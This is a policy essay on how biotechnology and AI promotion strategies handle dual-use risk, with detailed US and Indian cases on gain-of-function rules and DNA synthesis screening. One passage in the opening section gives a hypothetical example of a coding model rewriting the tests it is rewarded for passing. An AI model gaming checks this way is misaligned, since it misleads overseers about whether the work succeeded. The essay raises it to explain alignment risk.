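# Why national technology promotion strategies neglect dual-use risk, from biotechnology to AI

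## Promotion strategies, dual-use risk and how neglect can be judged

A technology promotion strategy is a government plan intended mainly to grow a technology, or the industry around it, within a country. Many governments have published such plans for biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). A typical plan sets a target for investment, jobs or market share and lists how the government will reach it, such as by funding research, training workers, speeding up approvals and helping young companies find money. Both technologies can also cause harm on a very large scale, by accident or on purpose, and critics accuse governments of neglecting that danger when promoting them. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what a promotion strategy is for and what else the government has done about the danger.

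Ministries of science, industry or the economy usually write these strategies, addressing them to companies, investors, universities and the officials who control budgets. Britain's National Vision for Engineering Biology (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is a typical example. In it, "engineering biology" means designing, scaling up and selling products derived from biology. Other governments plan for the "bioeconomy", meaning economic activity based on biological resources or biotechnology, though each defines that term in its own way.

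The National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020), a study by the body that advises the US government on science, illustrates the worries behind such plans. Under "failure to promote", the committee listed too little public research money, too few skilled workers, uncertain patent rights, inefficient regulation, and research rules stricter than those abroad, such as restrictions on work with particular pathogens. So a safety rule can appear in a promotion strategy as a threat to growth. The committee also discussed biological weapons and other misuse in the same chapter, which shows that one document can address both promotion and misuse.

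Nobody is legally required to follow a strategy. Ministers can miss its targets or drop it after an election without breaking any rule, whereas a statute creates duties that courts enforce. Many measures fall between the two. Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, a survey of how governments control dangerous biology, lists treaties, national laws, departmental policies, guidelines and scientific codes, some binding and some not. Calling a measure a "policy" does not show whether it is binding. In the glossary of the World Health Organization's advice to governments, *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), the word covers everything from laws to training. Funding conditions are a common intermediate case. Under the U.S. Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can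 lose access to federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a statute.

### Dual use and related terms

The National Academies distinguish two senses of "dual-use". In export control, it describes goods made for commercial markets that armed forces can also use. A fermenter, the steel tank in which companies grow microbes for medicines, is dual-use in this sense because a weapons programme could grow pathogens in it. In science, the term describes legitimate research that someone could use to cause harm. Knowing how to synthesise the extinct 1918 influenza virus helps health agencies watch for similar strains, but it could also help someone recreate the virus. Dual-use risk here means the risk that people use knowledge, tools or products made for good ends to cause serious harm.

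Biosafety and biosecurity differ by intent. The WHO defines biosafety as the measures that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. If a researcher developing a vaccine catches the disease from a leaking vial, biosafety has failed. Biosecurity, in the WHO's usage, protects agents, equipment, data and skills against theft, diversion and misuse. The standard example is the letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and injured seventeen in the United States in 2001. According to Harris, "biosecurity" came into use after the letters to describe efforts to stop terrorists from getting pathogens. The letters were a focusing event, meaning an accident, attack or scandal that moves a risk up the political agenda.

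Dual-use research of concern (DURC), a category that took shape in American policy, is narrower than dual-use research in general. It covers peaceful research that someone could misapply with little or no modification. In a famous case from 2001, Australian scientists looking for a contraceptive to control mice unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus. Their published paper showed, in effect, how someone might make a pathogen more virulent.

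For AI, the corresponding terms are misuse risk and alignment risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to cause harm. In the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans's essay *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022) describes a drug company whose researchers had built models to predict toxicity so that they could avoid it. When they were invited to speak at a security conference, they told the software to seek toxicity instead. In under six hours, it produced designs for 40,000 probably lethal molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Concern about biological misuse is also growing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert statement from April 2026, which warned that biological misuse requires less expertise as AI gets better at tasks such as pathogen design.

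Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It can arise without a malicious user. Suppose a developer rewards a programming model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to rewrite the tests. Nobody asked for that, and checking the user's identity would not have prevented it. The worst cases approach what regulators call loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment as one source. Judging governments requires separating misalignment from misuse, because a rule against misuse may do nothing about misalignment, just as a good biosafety law may do nothing about theft.

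### How synthesis screening works

Synthesis screening is a biosecurity measure that comes up in almost every country's debate. Laboratories buy custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, a string of chemical letters called nucleotides, and under screening the company checks the buyer and the sequence before it ships. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out the usual steps. The provider first verifies the customer's name, address and purpose, and asks for at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication history. Software then checks every order of 50 nucleotides or more. It looks for the closest known match to each 50-nucleotide stretch (or each 16-amino-acid stretch of the protein it would encode), which reduces false alarms from genes that dangerous and harmless organisms share. If the closest match is a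 "sequence of concern", one that is known to contribute to disease or toxicity and belongs to a regulated agent, the provider asks the customer to show that the order is legitimate. If the answers don't satisfy the provider, it should report the order to the police.

*CRC-Screen* (2026) describes two known gaps in screening. Some fragments are too short for the software to detect, and AI can redesign a protein so that it keeps its function but its sequence no longer resembles the original. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, can bypass the provider altogether, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that screening practice varies substantially among the companies that do screen. Screening in the United States began as a voluntary industry practice. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces its move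 into executive policy and proposed legislation, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

### The division-of-labour objection

A government's strategy for promoting biotechnology may leave out weapons, theft and laboratory leaks because another ministry already deals with those risks under another law. Leaving them out doesn't by itself show that the government neglects them.

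Britain shows that this defence can be serious. In 2023 the government set out its growth ambitions in the National Vision and its plans against biological threats in a separate Biological Security Strategy. DSIT then issued the screening guidance, which is voluntary but adds to criminal statutes, some of them decades older. Under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, a person who makes a biological weapon faces life imprisonment. Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 controls which laboratories may hold certain pathogens, and offenders face up to five years in prison. Someone who read only the National Vision would miss nearly all of these measures.

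The objection therefore shows that a strategy's omission of dual-use risk isn't enough to establish that the country neglects it. But the separate instrument meant to cover that risk may be inadequate or may not exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes a US system that has plenty of biosecurity tools but is still "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. At the workshops behind the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026), Kavita Berger of the Academies' staff observed that existing frameworks deal mainly with pathogens, toxins and genetically modified organisms, while much of the new biotechnology involves none of these or combines biology with computing. The U.S. Government policy on high-risk research, for instance, doesn't prohibit purely computational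 design of biological agents unless certain foreign parties are involved. A government that spends heavily on AI-designed biology may thus be expanding the activity that its separate safety rules cover least.

### The four checks

Judging neglect fairly requires looking at both the strategy and the government's other measures. For each, the four main checks are whether it names the risk, assigns responsibility for managing it, funds that work, and sets binding rules.

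A government names a risk when it identifies the harm specifically enough for a reader to tell an accident from deliberate misuse or, in AI, misuse from misalignment. A promise of "safe and responsible innovation" is too vague to count. A government assigns the risk when it gives a particular body the job of dealing with it. If that body must also promote the technology, an arrangement known as a dual mandate, the check is still met, but a reader would need to know which duty takes priority when the two conflict. A government funds the task when it provides money or staff for it. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) tells governments that adequate resources for training and for spreading its guidance are essential, and an office without a budget can't do much of either. Finally, a rule is binding when people who break it face a penalty, though it always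 matters exactly who has to comply.

The newest American policy on synthesis screening shows that the answers can be mixed. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, and Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, reviewed it a week later in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026). The policy names the risk and assigns the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will write the standards and test the screening software. Funding is doubtful, since NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". The rules are binding, with up to five years' exclusion from federal money for violations, but they apply only to people and institutions that take federal life-science funds. A privately financed laboratory can still buy from a supplier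 that screens nothing. The policy therefore passes on two counts, is uncertain on a third and passes partly on a fourth, which is more useful to report than a single verdict of "covered" or "neglected".

A country passes overall only if its government meets all four checks for the same risk, whether in the strategy or elsewhere, and its binding rules cover the people whose activity the strategy is meant to increase. Two invented countries show how much this result can differ from a judgement based on the strategies alone. In country A, the economy ministry's bioeconomy plan never mentions misuse, so the plan fails the first check. But an older statute requires every DNA supplier, whoever its customers are, to screen orders for potential misuse. A health inspectorate with its own budget enforces the statute, and suppliers that fail to screen lose their licences, so country A passes overall.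 Country B's strategy passes the first check because it has a whole chapter on engineered pathogens and promises a national biosecurity office. Three years later, the government has neither opened nor funded the office, and suppliers have only a voluntary code to follow, so country B fails overall.

The checks don't settle how much attention a risk deserves. Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist who spoke at the National Academies workshops, noted that deliberate misuse of biology is very rare, because few people want to do it and because biology is hard. The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to make a biological weapon, failed, and attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical one instead. A government could weigh such facts and reasonably decide to spend little on biosecurity. That judgement might be mistaken, but it would be unfair to call it neglect. A government that made the decision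 deliberately probably has a risk assessment, so looking for one is one way to tell the difference.

### What word counts can show

A quick way to compare dozens of strategies is to search them for words such as "biosecurity", "misuse" or "dual-use" and count the hits. Other people can repeat the search, and it can reveal changes between two editions of the same plan. If a search for a broad set of related terms finds nothing, the strategy has very likely failed the first check. But the count gives almost no information about the other three checks, and none about laws that the searcher didn't include.

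Search hits are harder to interpret than their absence because, as the WHO cautions, its terms may have other meanings elsewhere. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, "biosecurity" includes protection against naturally occurring disease, so a strategy that uses the word this way could score well because of its vaccine programme. A ministry may use "dual-use" to advertise a technology's value to the armed forces. The National Academies use "protecting the bioeconomy" to mean stopping the theft of trade secrets as well as preventing biological attacks.

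The term for a subject can also change. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, states that the July 2026 policy on high-risk research replaces the 2024 policy on DURC. Its central term is "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, which the government now refuses to fund. A researcher who counted mentions of "DURC" in American documents could therefore find fewer of them in the year that the government banned federal funding for some of the riskiest experiments. Reading each mention in context would catch the military and vaccine cases, but to catch this one the researcher would have to know that the new policy exists.

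## United States biotechnology: growth plans and misuse rules made separately

American officials have written plans for growing biotechnology since the 1980s and rules against its misuse since the 2000s, nearly always in separate documents. The growth plans therefore show little of the thought Washington has given to misuse. It is less clear whether the misuse rules cover the laboratories and companies that the growth plans try to multiply. Most of the rules are conditions attached to federal grants, so whether they apply depends largely on who pays for the work.

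### Product rules, grant rules and criminal law

The federal government was using grants to control risky biology long before bioterrorism became a major concern. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for experiments that join DNA from different organisms. The guidelines still apply, and NIH (2026) describes them as a term and condition of its awards, so they bind the institutions it supports. Companies that take no NIH money may follow them voluntarily.

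By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell engineered products and test engineered microbes outdoors, but it was unclear which agency could give permission. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) settled this with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. OSTP judged that existing statutes were enough and divided the products among three agencies. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many industrial microbes, and the Department of Agriculture plants and anything that might become a plant pest. Regulators were to assess the hazards of each product regardless of how it was made.

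These product rules bind private firms, but the harms OSTP had in mind were ones such as toxic food, weedy crops and microbes that upset an ecosystem. Someone who orders DNA to build a virus isn't asking to market anything, so none of the three agencies reviews the order. The Framework is still the basis of American biotechnology regulation, and later growth plans mostly call for the agencies to apply it faster.

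Congress dealt with biological weapons in separate laws. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 made developing or possessing one a federal crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment. Statutes of 1996 and 2002 created what is now the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires public and private laboratories to register before holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) calls this programme a "partial exception" in a country with no overarching, enforceable federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. Because the programme works from a list, a laboratory that makes an unlisted microbe more dangerous may not have to register.

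### An advisory board and the H5N1 dispute

Neither the weapons statute nor the registration scheme was designed to deal with dangerous knowledge from legitimate research. The Australian mousepox paper of 2001 was an early warning. In 2002 another team made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says this demonstrated that gene synthesis was dual-use.

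The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, addressed the misuse of biological research in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). Its committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, including making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen resistant to drugs and helping a pathogen spread. The committee proposed a system that relied mainly on scientists policing themselves. The biosafety committees that universities already had under the NIH guidelines would do the first review, and a national board of scientists and security experts would advise them.

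The health department created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board could advise but could not stop an experiment or a publication. In 2007 it proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) and a system for overseeing such research. The government took nearly five years to adopt a policy based on that work, and did so during a public dispute.

The row was over two bird flu papers that NIH-funded teams submitted in 2011. They described H5N1 viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air on its own. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University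 of Wisconsin had put a mutated H5 surface protein on the 2009 pandemic flu virus.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. It worried that a full account would show readers how to cause a pandemic. Supporters of publication replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, and that it was important to know H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in the research in January 2012. Participants at a WHO meeting in February favoured full publication. At the end of March, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board agreed, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

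The argument over publication came too late to affect the experiments. NIH had funded them without any regular procedure for assessing in advance whether the knowledge would be dangerous, although Fink's committee had recommended such a review eight years earlier.

### Four weeks in the spring of 2012

On 29 March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the two papers, the government issued its first DURC policy. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, anthrax and highly pathogenic bird flu. Agencies that found such work had to assess its risks and agree with the researchers on ways to reduce them. The policy did not cover research without federal funding.

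Four weeks later, on 26 April, OSTP released the White House's *National Bioeconomy Blueprint* (2012). Its purpose was economic growth, along with better health and cleaner energy. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, summarises the plan in *National Bioeconomy Blueprint to Strengthen Bioscience Research* (2012). The aims it lists include investing in research, moving inventions from the laboratory to the market, and reforming regulations to make them faster, cheaper and more predictable "while protecting human and environmental health".

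Only one sentence in the Blueprint bears directly on misuse. The White House wrote that advances in biology raise ethical and security issues that are "top priorities" for the administration but "go beyond the scope of this document". The Blueprint itself thus makes the division-of-labour defence, so it is a good case for testing whether that defence holds.

The administration that issued the growth plan was also thinking about misuse, and had issued a policy on it the previous month. Existing rules covered possession fairly well too. All 15 agents in the DURC policy were also select agents, so a private company could not keep any of them without registering. Under the select agent programme, inspectors check containment, security and staff, and registered organisations need prior approval for a few experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a useful drug.

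The defence is weaker for the activity that the *National Bioeconomy Blueprint* was trying to increase. The four notes to the Blueprint's sentence on security refer readers to the biosecurity advisory board, a bioethics report on synthetic biology, the national strategy for countering biological threats, and a conference on the Biological Weapons Convention. A company that followed all four would have found advice, a government plan and an agreement among states, but no procedure for reviewing its own experiments. The notes don't cite the DURC policy, which may be an accident of timing, since the White House had been working on the Blueprint since the previous September.

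The Blueprint didn't cite the DURC policy, but the policy wouldn't have applied to a privately funded start-up anyway. If a university team used a federal grant to study how a listed virus evades immunity, the funding agency had to review the project. That review ended if the team founded a company and continued the work with investors' money, and the Blueprint encouraged this kind of move from laboratory to market. DNA suppliers didn't have to screen the company's orders either, because the health department's 2010 guidance to them was voluntary.

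### The limits of the policies from 2014 to 2024

The government revised its misuse policy three times in the next dozen years. In 2014 it required universities and other grantees to set up their own reviews. For the first time, the policy also covered some research without federal money, because an institution that took federal life-science funds had to review all its work on the 15 agents, whoever paid for it. That same year, the government's own laboratories had a series of accidents, including possible exposures to live anthrax at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials then paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

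The pause ended in 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals for research that might create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". The 2024 policy combined this review with the DURC rules and lengthened the list of agents. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) compares policy instruments and still lists "gaps for privately funded work" as the limitation of the 2024 policy.

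| Policy | Research covered | What it required | Research without federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | Agencies review the projects they fund | Not covered |
| 2014 institutional policy | The same | Grantees run their own reviews | Covered only at institutions that also take federal life-science funds |
| 2017 pathogen guidance | Work likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Department reviews the proposal before funding | Not covered |
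| 2024 combined policy | Both types of research, with more agents | Grantees and funding agencies both review | Gap remained |
| May 2025 order | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Agencies suspend funding; officials write a new policy | Officials to produce a strategy within 180 days |
| July 2026 policy | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | Ban on federal funding; a board reviews borderline projects | Grantees must report it; others "strongly encouraged" to oversee it |

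A dispute in 2022 showed that federal review of an experiment could depend on who paid for it. Researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice they infected, while the early strain by itself killed all the mice infected with it. NIH officials said that the team should have told them beforehand. The university answered that it had no duty to report, because it had paid for the experiments itself and NIH grants had only helped to develop the tools. Its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work.

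It is uncertain how much danger the private gap adds. Most biotechnology companies make drugs, enzymes or crops and have no commercial reason to make a virus more transmissible. Those that handle the most dangerous known pathogens must register. These are reasons to think the risk is small now, but a successful growth plan would weaken them by producing more private laboratories with more capable tools. Zhang lists small private laboratories, contract research firms and do-it-yourself biology groups among the places that may operate outside institutional oversight.

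### The 2022 bioeconomy order and the 2025 commission

President Biden's Executive Order 14081, of 12 September 2022, came closest to addressing growth and misuse in one document. LegisTrack's *Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Innovation* (2022), a summary of the order, describes a government-wide initiative to advance American leadership in biotechnology, with safety and security among its priorities. The order also established a Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative. It directed agencies that funded life-science research to prioritize research on safer laboratory practice and better security, and to use their grants to encourage both. It gave the health and homeland security departments 180 days to write a plan.

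Funding was less certain because an executive order cannot appropriate money. The funding the White House announced that week included $1 billion from the Defense Department over five years for bioindustrial plants, and another $200 million for their biosecurity and cybersecurity. The second sum is substantial, but protecting plants from thieves and hackers does little to stop legitimate customers from misusing the plants' products.

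President Trump revoked the order on 14 March 2025, which also removed the legal basis for the biosafety initiative. The White House complained that the order had put federal resources into radical biotechnology under the guise of environmental policy. The revocation is an awkward precedent for people who want governments to write misuse controls into their growth strategies, because controls that exist only in a strategy end when it does. The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 survived several changes of economic policy because they were separate.

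On 8 April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created to study the field, published the next major growth plan. The commission, chaired by Senator Todd Young, could only make recommendations. It warned that China was close to dominating biotechnology and asked for at least $15 billion over five years, a coordination office in the White House and simpler regulation. It also asked Congress to direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible research. But its main security concern was what a rival state could do with superior biotechnology, and its main answer was for the United States to move faster.

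### The order of May 2025 and its late replacement

On 5 May 2025, less than four weeks after the commission reported, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. As in 2012, different bodies issued a document on growth and one on misuse within a month of each other. This time, though, the misuse document used some of the language of growth. In it, Trump undertook to balance preventing catastrophe with "driving global leadership in biotechnology". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), has a section on American biotechnology "dominance".

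Trump's order of 5 May 2025 directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The suspension came quickly, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists implementing notices from 7 May and 18 June 2025. Replacing the 2024 policy, which had been due to take effect on 6 May 2025, took much longer. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, but they issued the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

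That policy is now in force. Its seven outcomes closely follow those of the 2012 policy, from increasing transmissibility to recreating an extinct pathogen. But the U.S. Government replaced the list of agents with a definition covering any microbe or toxin that can cause disease or other harm. It also replaced review with a ban on federal funding for work that would produce one of the outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". If a project only might produce one of the outcomes, a new review board must consider it and advise the funding agency. Researchers have to certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the definitions, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

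Under the policy, an institution that takes federal life-science funds must look for dangerous gain-of-function research that it conducts with non-federal money, and report it to the government once a year. The policy "strongly" encourages the institution to have procedures for stopping such work, but doesn't require it to stop. An institution with no federal funding doesn't have to report, though failing to adopt equivalent oversight may count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. These rules are hard to reconcile with the policy's opening, where the government declares that such research should not take place "in any circumstance". Trump's order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, or by November 2025. The July policy, issued eight months after that deadline, left the matter for an interagency working group to "explore".

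Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the review board and until 17 November to give institutions detailed guidance. Elsewhere, the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, which would be mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review system exist. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, this leaves 40 projects on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

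Those projects show that a government can also overreact to dual-use risk. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would cause confusion. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and that the society's strategy chief wanted investment in safer facilities and training instead of prohibitions. If the critics are right, the government now restricts some fairly safe research that it funds but leaves much riskier research alone when others fund it.

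OSTP still has to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), this monitoring takes the place of a funding ban in that area. NIH has not yet finalized its August 2026 proposal to replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA with a biosafety policy for all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. Comments closed on 19 October. The new policy would still be a condition of NIH funding, as the guidelines have been since 1976.

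### Rules and bills on synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening has followed a similar course. Epstein and colleagues describe its history as a series of reactive steps by government and industry, starting with screening software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s. The ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page records the first real requirement, which obliged recipients of federal life-science money to buy only from suppliers that screened. According to Rutgers University's guidance for its researchers, suppliers had to declare publicly from 26 April 2025 that they complied, and had to screen orders of 200 nucleotides or more, with the threshold falling to 50 in October 2026. Trump ordered a revision of the framework nine days after the April start date.

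The revision was due within 90 days but took 18 months. Under the policy of 5 November 2026, suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. CITI Program, a research-training company, explains in its guide *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, which must use screening systems that NIST has verified. NTI adds that a benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The rules come fully into force in October 2027, so the 50-nucleotide threshold may arrive up to a year later than scheduled under the old framework, but with much better checking.

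Some gaps remain even for federally funded buyers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could order short pieces of DNA from several suppliers and join them together, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers may offer to trade in or buy back machines already in laboratories, but they don't have to.

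Rules for private buyers are up to Congress. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every gene synthesis supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. It would also provide for audits and for tests that try to get dangerous orders past the screeners. A narrower bill would have NIST write technical standards. In the House, H.R. 10197 was introduced on 31 August 2026 and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

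Industry opposition doesn't seem to explain the delay. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a law, because firms that screen now compete with firms that save money by not screening. Hopkins also finds support from both parties and from industry, but identifies congressional gridlock as an obstacle. Many proposals already exist, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a 15-page appendix of those on biosecurity and AI.

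### The four checks

The United States passes the first check because successive DURC policies have described the dangerous experiments in detail, and the screening policies have done so for dangerous orders. The 1986 Framework did not deal with deliberate misuse, and the 2012 Blueprint mentioned security only to set it aside.

It also passes the second test, with a reservation about independence. NIH and other agencies fund research and also police it, a form of dual mandate. The July 2026 policy moves the review of borderline projects to a separate board, but the funding agencies establish that board, and it only makes recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the work.

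The July policy specifies no funding for the new board or for the reviews that universities must carry out, and NIST's screening duties depend on money that Congress may not provide. Meanwhile, the commission on biotechnology has asked for $15 billion to expand the field. Reviewing experiments costs far less than building an industry, but reviewers without funding will struggle to keep up with a growing number of projects.

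Whether the United States passes the test for binding rules depends on how a laboratory is funded. A laboratory with federal life-science money faces serious penalties under both 2026 policies. One that relies on investors must obey the weapons statute and register any select agents, but it can otherwise make a pathogen more dangerous without federal review, and it can buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Since the growth plans aim above all to expand private industry, the United States fails the overall test. "Neglect" describes the law better than it describes the executive branch's attitude. Officials have acknowledged in writing the gap in rules for private laboratories, and Trump ordered a strategy to close it, but 14 years after the first DURC policy, Congress has yet to pass a law requiring review of dangerous experiments or screening of DNA orders regardless of who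 pays.

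## India: one department that promotes and regulates biotechnology

India's main biosafety rules rest on an environmental statute, so they apply to anyone who handles a hazardous or genetically engineered organism, in a public or private laboratory, whereas American rules on misuse mostly depend on who funds the work. But the Indian rules deal with accidents and environmental damage and barely address deliberate misuse. The department that runs part of the safety review is also responsible for growing the industry, which makes India a good case for studying the effects of a dual mandate.

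### How one department got both jobs

India created its Department of Biotechnology in 1986, when the industry barely existed (Naik, *Reimagining India's Biotechnology Governance*, 2026). The department, part of the Ministry of Science and Technology, funds research and training, and it set up an agency called BIRAC to back young companies. According to the *Roadmap for Building India as a Leading BioEconomy Powerhouse by 2035* (2026), a growth plan from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, BIRAC has supported more than 4,500 innovators and put 800 products on the market.

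The department took on safety early. It chose the committee that drafted its *Recombinant DNA Safety Guidelines*, in which it said it had "the mandate in this area". This was probably a practical arrangement, since few officials elsewhere would have understood the techniques.

The arrangement became law in December 1989 through the Ministry of Environment & Forests' *Manufacture, Use, Import, Export and Storage of Hazardous Micro Organisms* rules (1989), which set up six kinds of committee.

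| Committee | Where it sits | Main job | Department of Biotechnology's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Department of Biotechnology | Recommends safety regulations | Houses it |
| Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation | Department of Biotechnology | Monitors research and writes safety manuals | Houses it and has a seat |
| Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (originally "Approval") | Environment ministry | Approves large-scale use, production and release | Supplies the co-chair |
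| Institutional biosafety committees | Each laboratory or company | Oversee work on site and help plan for emergencies | Nominates a member |
| State coordination committees | State governments | Inspect, investigate and punish violations | None |
| District committees | District administrations | Visit sites and prepare for accidents | None |

The department's influence is therefore greatest over research. The environment ministry decides whether a company can produce at scale or release an organism, and the states are largely responsible for punishing violations.

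The rules are strong on paper. A company needs the appraisal committee's approval to import, make, use or sell hazardous microbes or engineered organisms, and inspectors may enter private premises. But in 2006 the government exempted makers and importers of certain genetically engineered medicines from the main approval rules, according to *Rules for the Manufacture, Use, Import, Export and Storage of Hazardous Micro-organisms* (2006) in FAOLEX, a UN legal database.

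The 1989 rules also forbid the "deliberate release" of engineered organisms. An attack would break that rule, but the ministry seems to have had field trials in mind, because the ban expressly covers release for experiments and the appraisal committee can grant exceptions. The list of pathogens does not single out likely weapons either, and it puts the anthrax bacterium in the same risk group as *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections.

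Enforcement has been patchy. *Biological Risks in India* (Sharma 2020), a study for the think tank Carnegie India, found that the appraisal committee had approved genetically modified cotton in Andhra Pradesh although the state had no state or district committees to monitor it. Some experts complained instead that officials demanded extra safety tests and delayed products. These complaints do not simply show a department favouring the industry it promotes.

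Parliament could have separated promotion from regulation in 2013, when the Ministry of Science and Technology introduced a bill to replace the research committee and the appraisal committee with an independent statutory body, the Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India. Only scientific experts would have sat on it, which Sharma considered a weakness because scientists may lack the training to make policy decisions and win public trust. The bill lapsed, and the committees stayed where they were. But the authority would have dealt with biosafety, so even full independence from the department would not have given it a duty to look for misuse.

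### BioE3 and the 2026 roadmap

The main growth policy is the Department of Biotechnology's 2024 *BioE3 Policy* (biotechnology for economy, environment and employment). It promotes biomanufacturing, the use of engineered cells to make products such as enzymes, proteins and medicines in commercial quantities. The department plans shared pilot plants for start-ups, hubs that combine biology with AI, and the removal of "regulatory roadblocks" to processes that use genetically modified organisms.

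The only mention of misuse is part of one sentence, in which the department promises "seamless integration of biosafety and biosecurity considerations". It sets no budget or rule for doing this and makes no body responsible for it. A table near the end assigns tasks to 15 ministries and agencies, but none concerns biosecurity. The table assigns the defence research organisation work on biopolymers and space food, and it omits the environment ministry, whose committee approves industrial production.

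The department also wants regulators to keep "the same stringency" while getting products to market faster. Regulators could do both, for example by adding reviewers or cutting duplicate reviews. But the department houses one of the reviewing committees, and its request for speed on behalf of the industry it funds is the clearest sign of the dual mandate in the policy.

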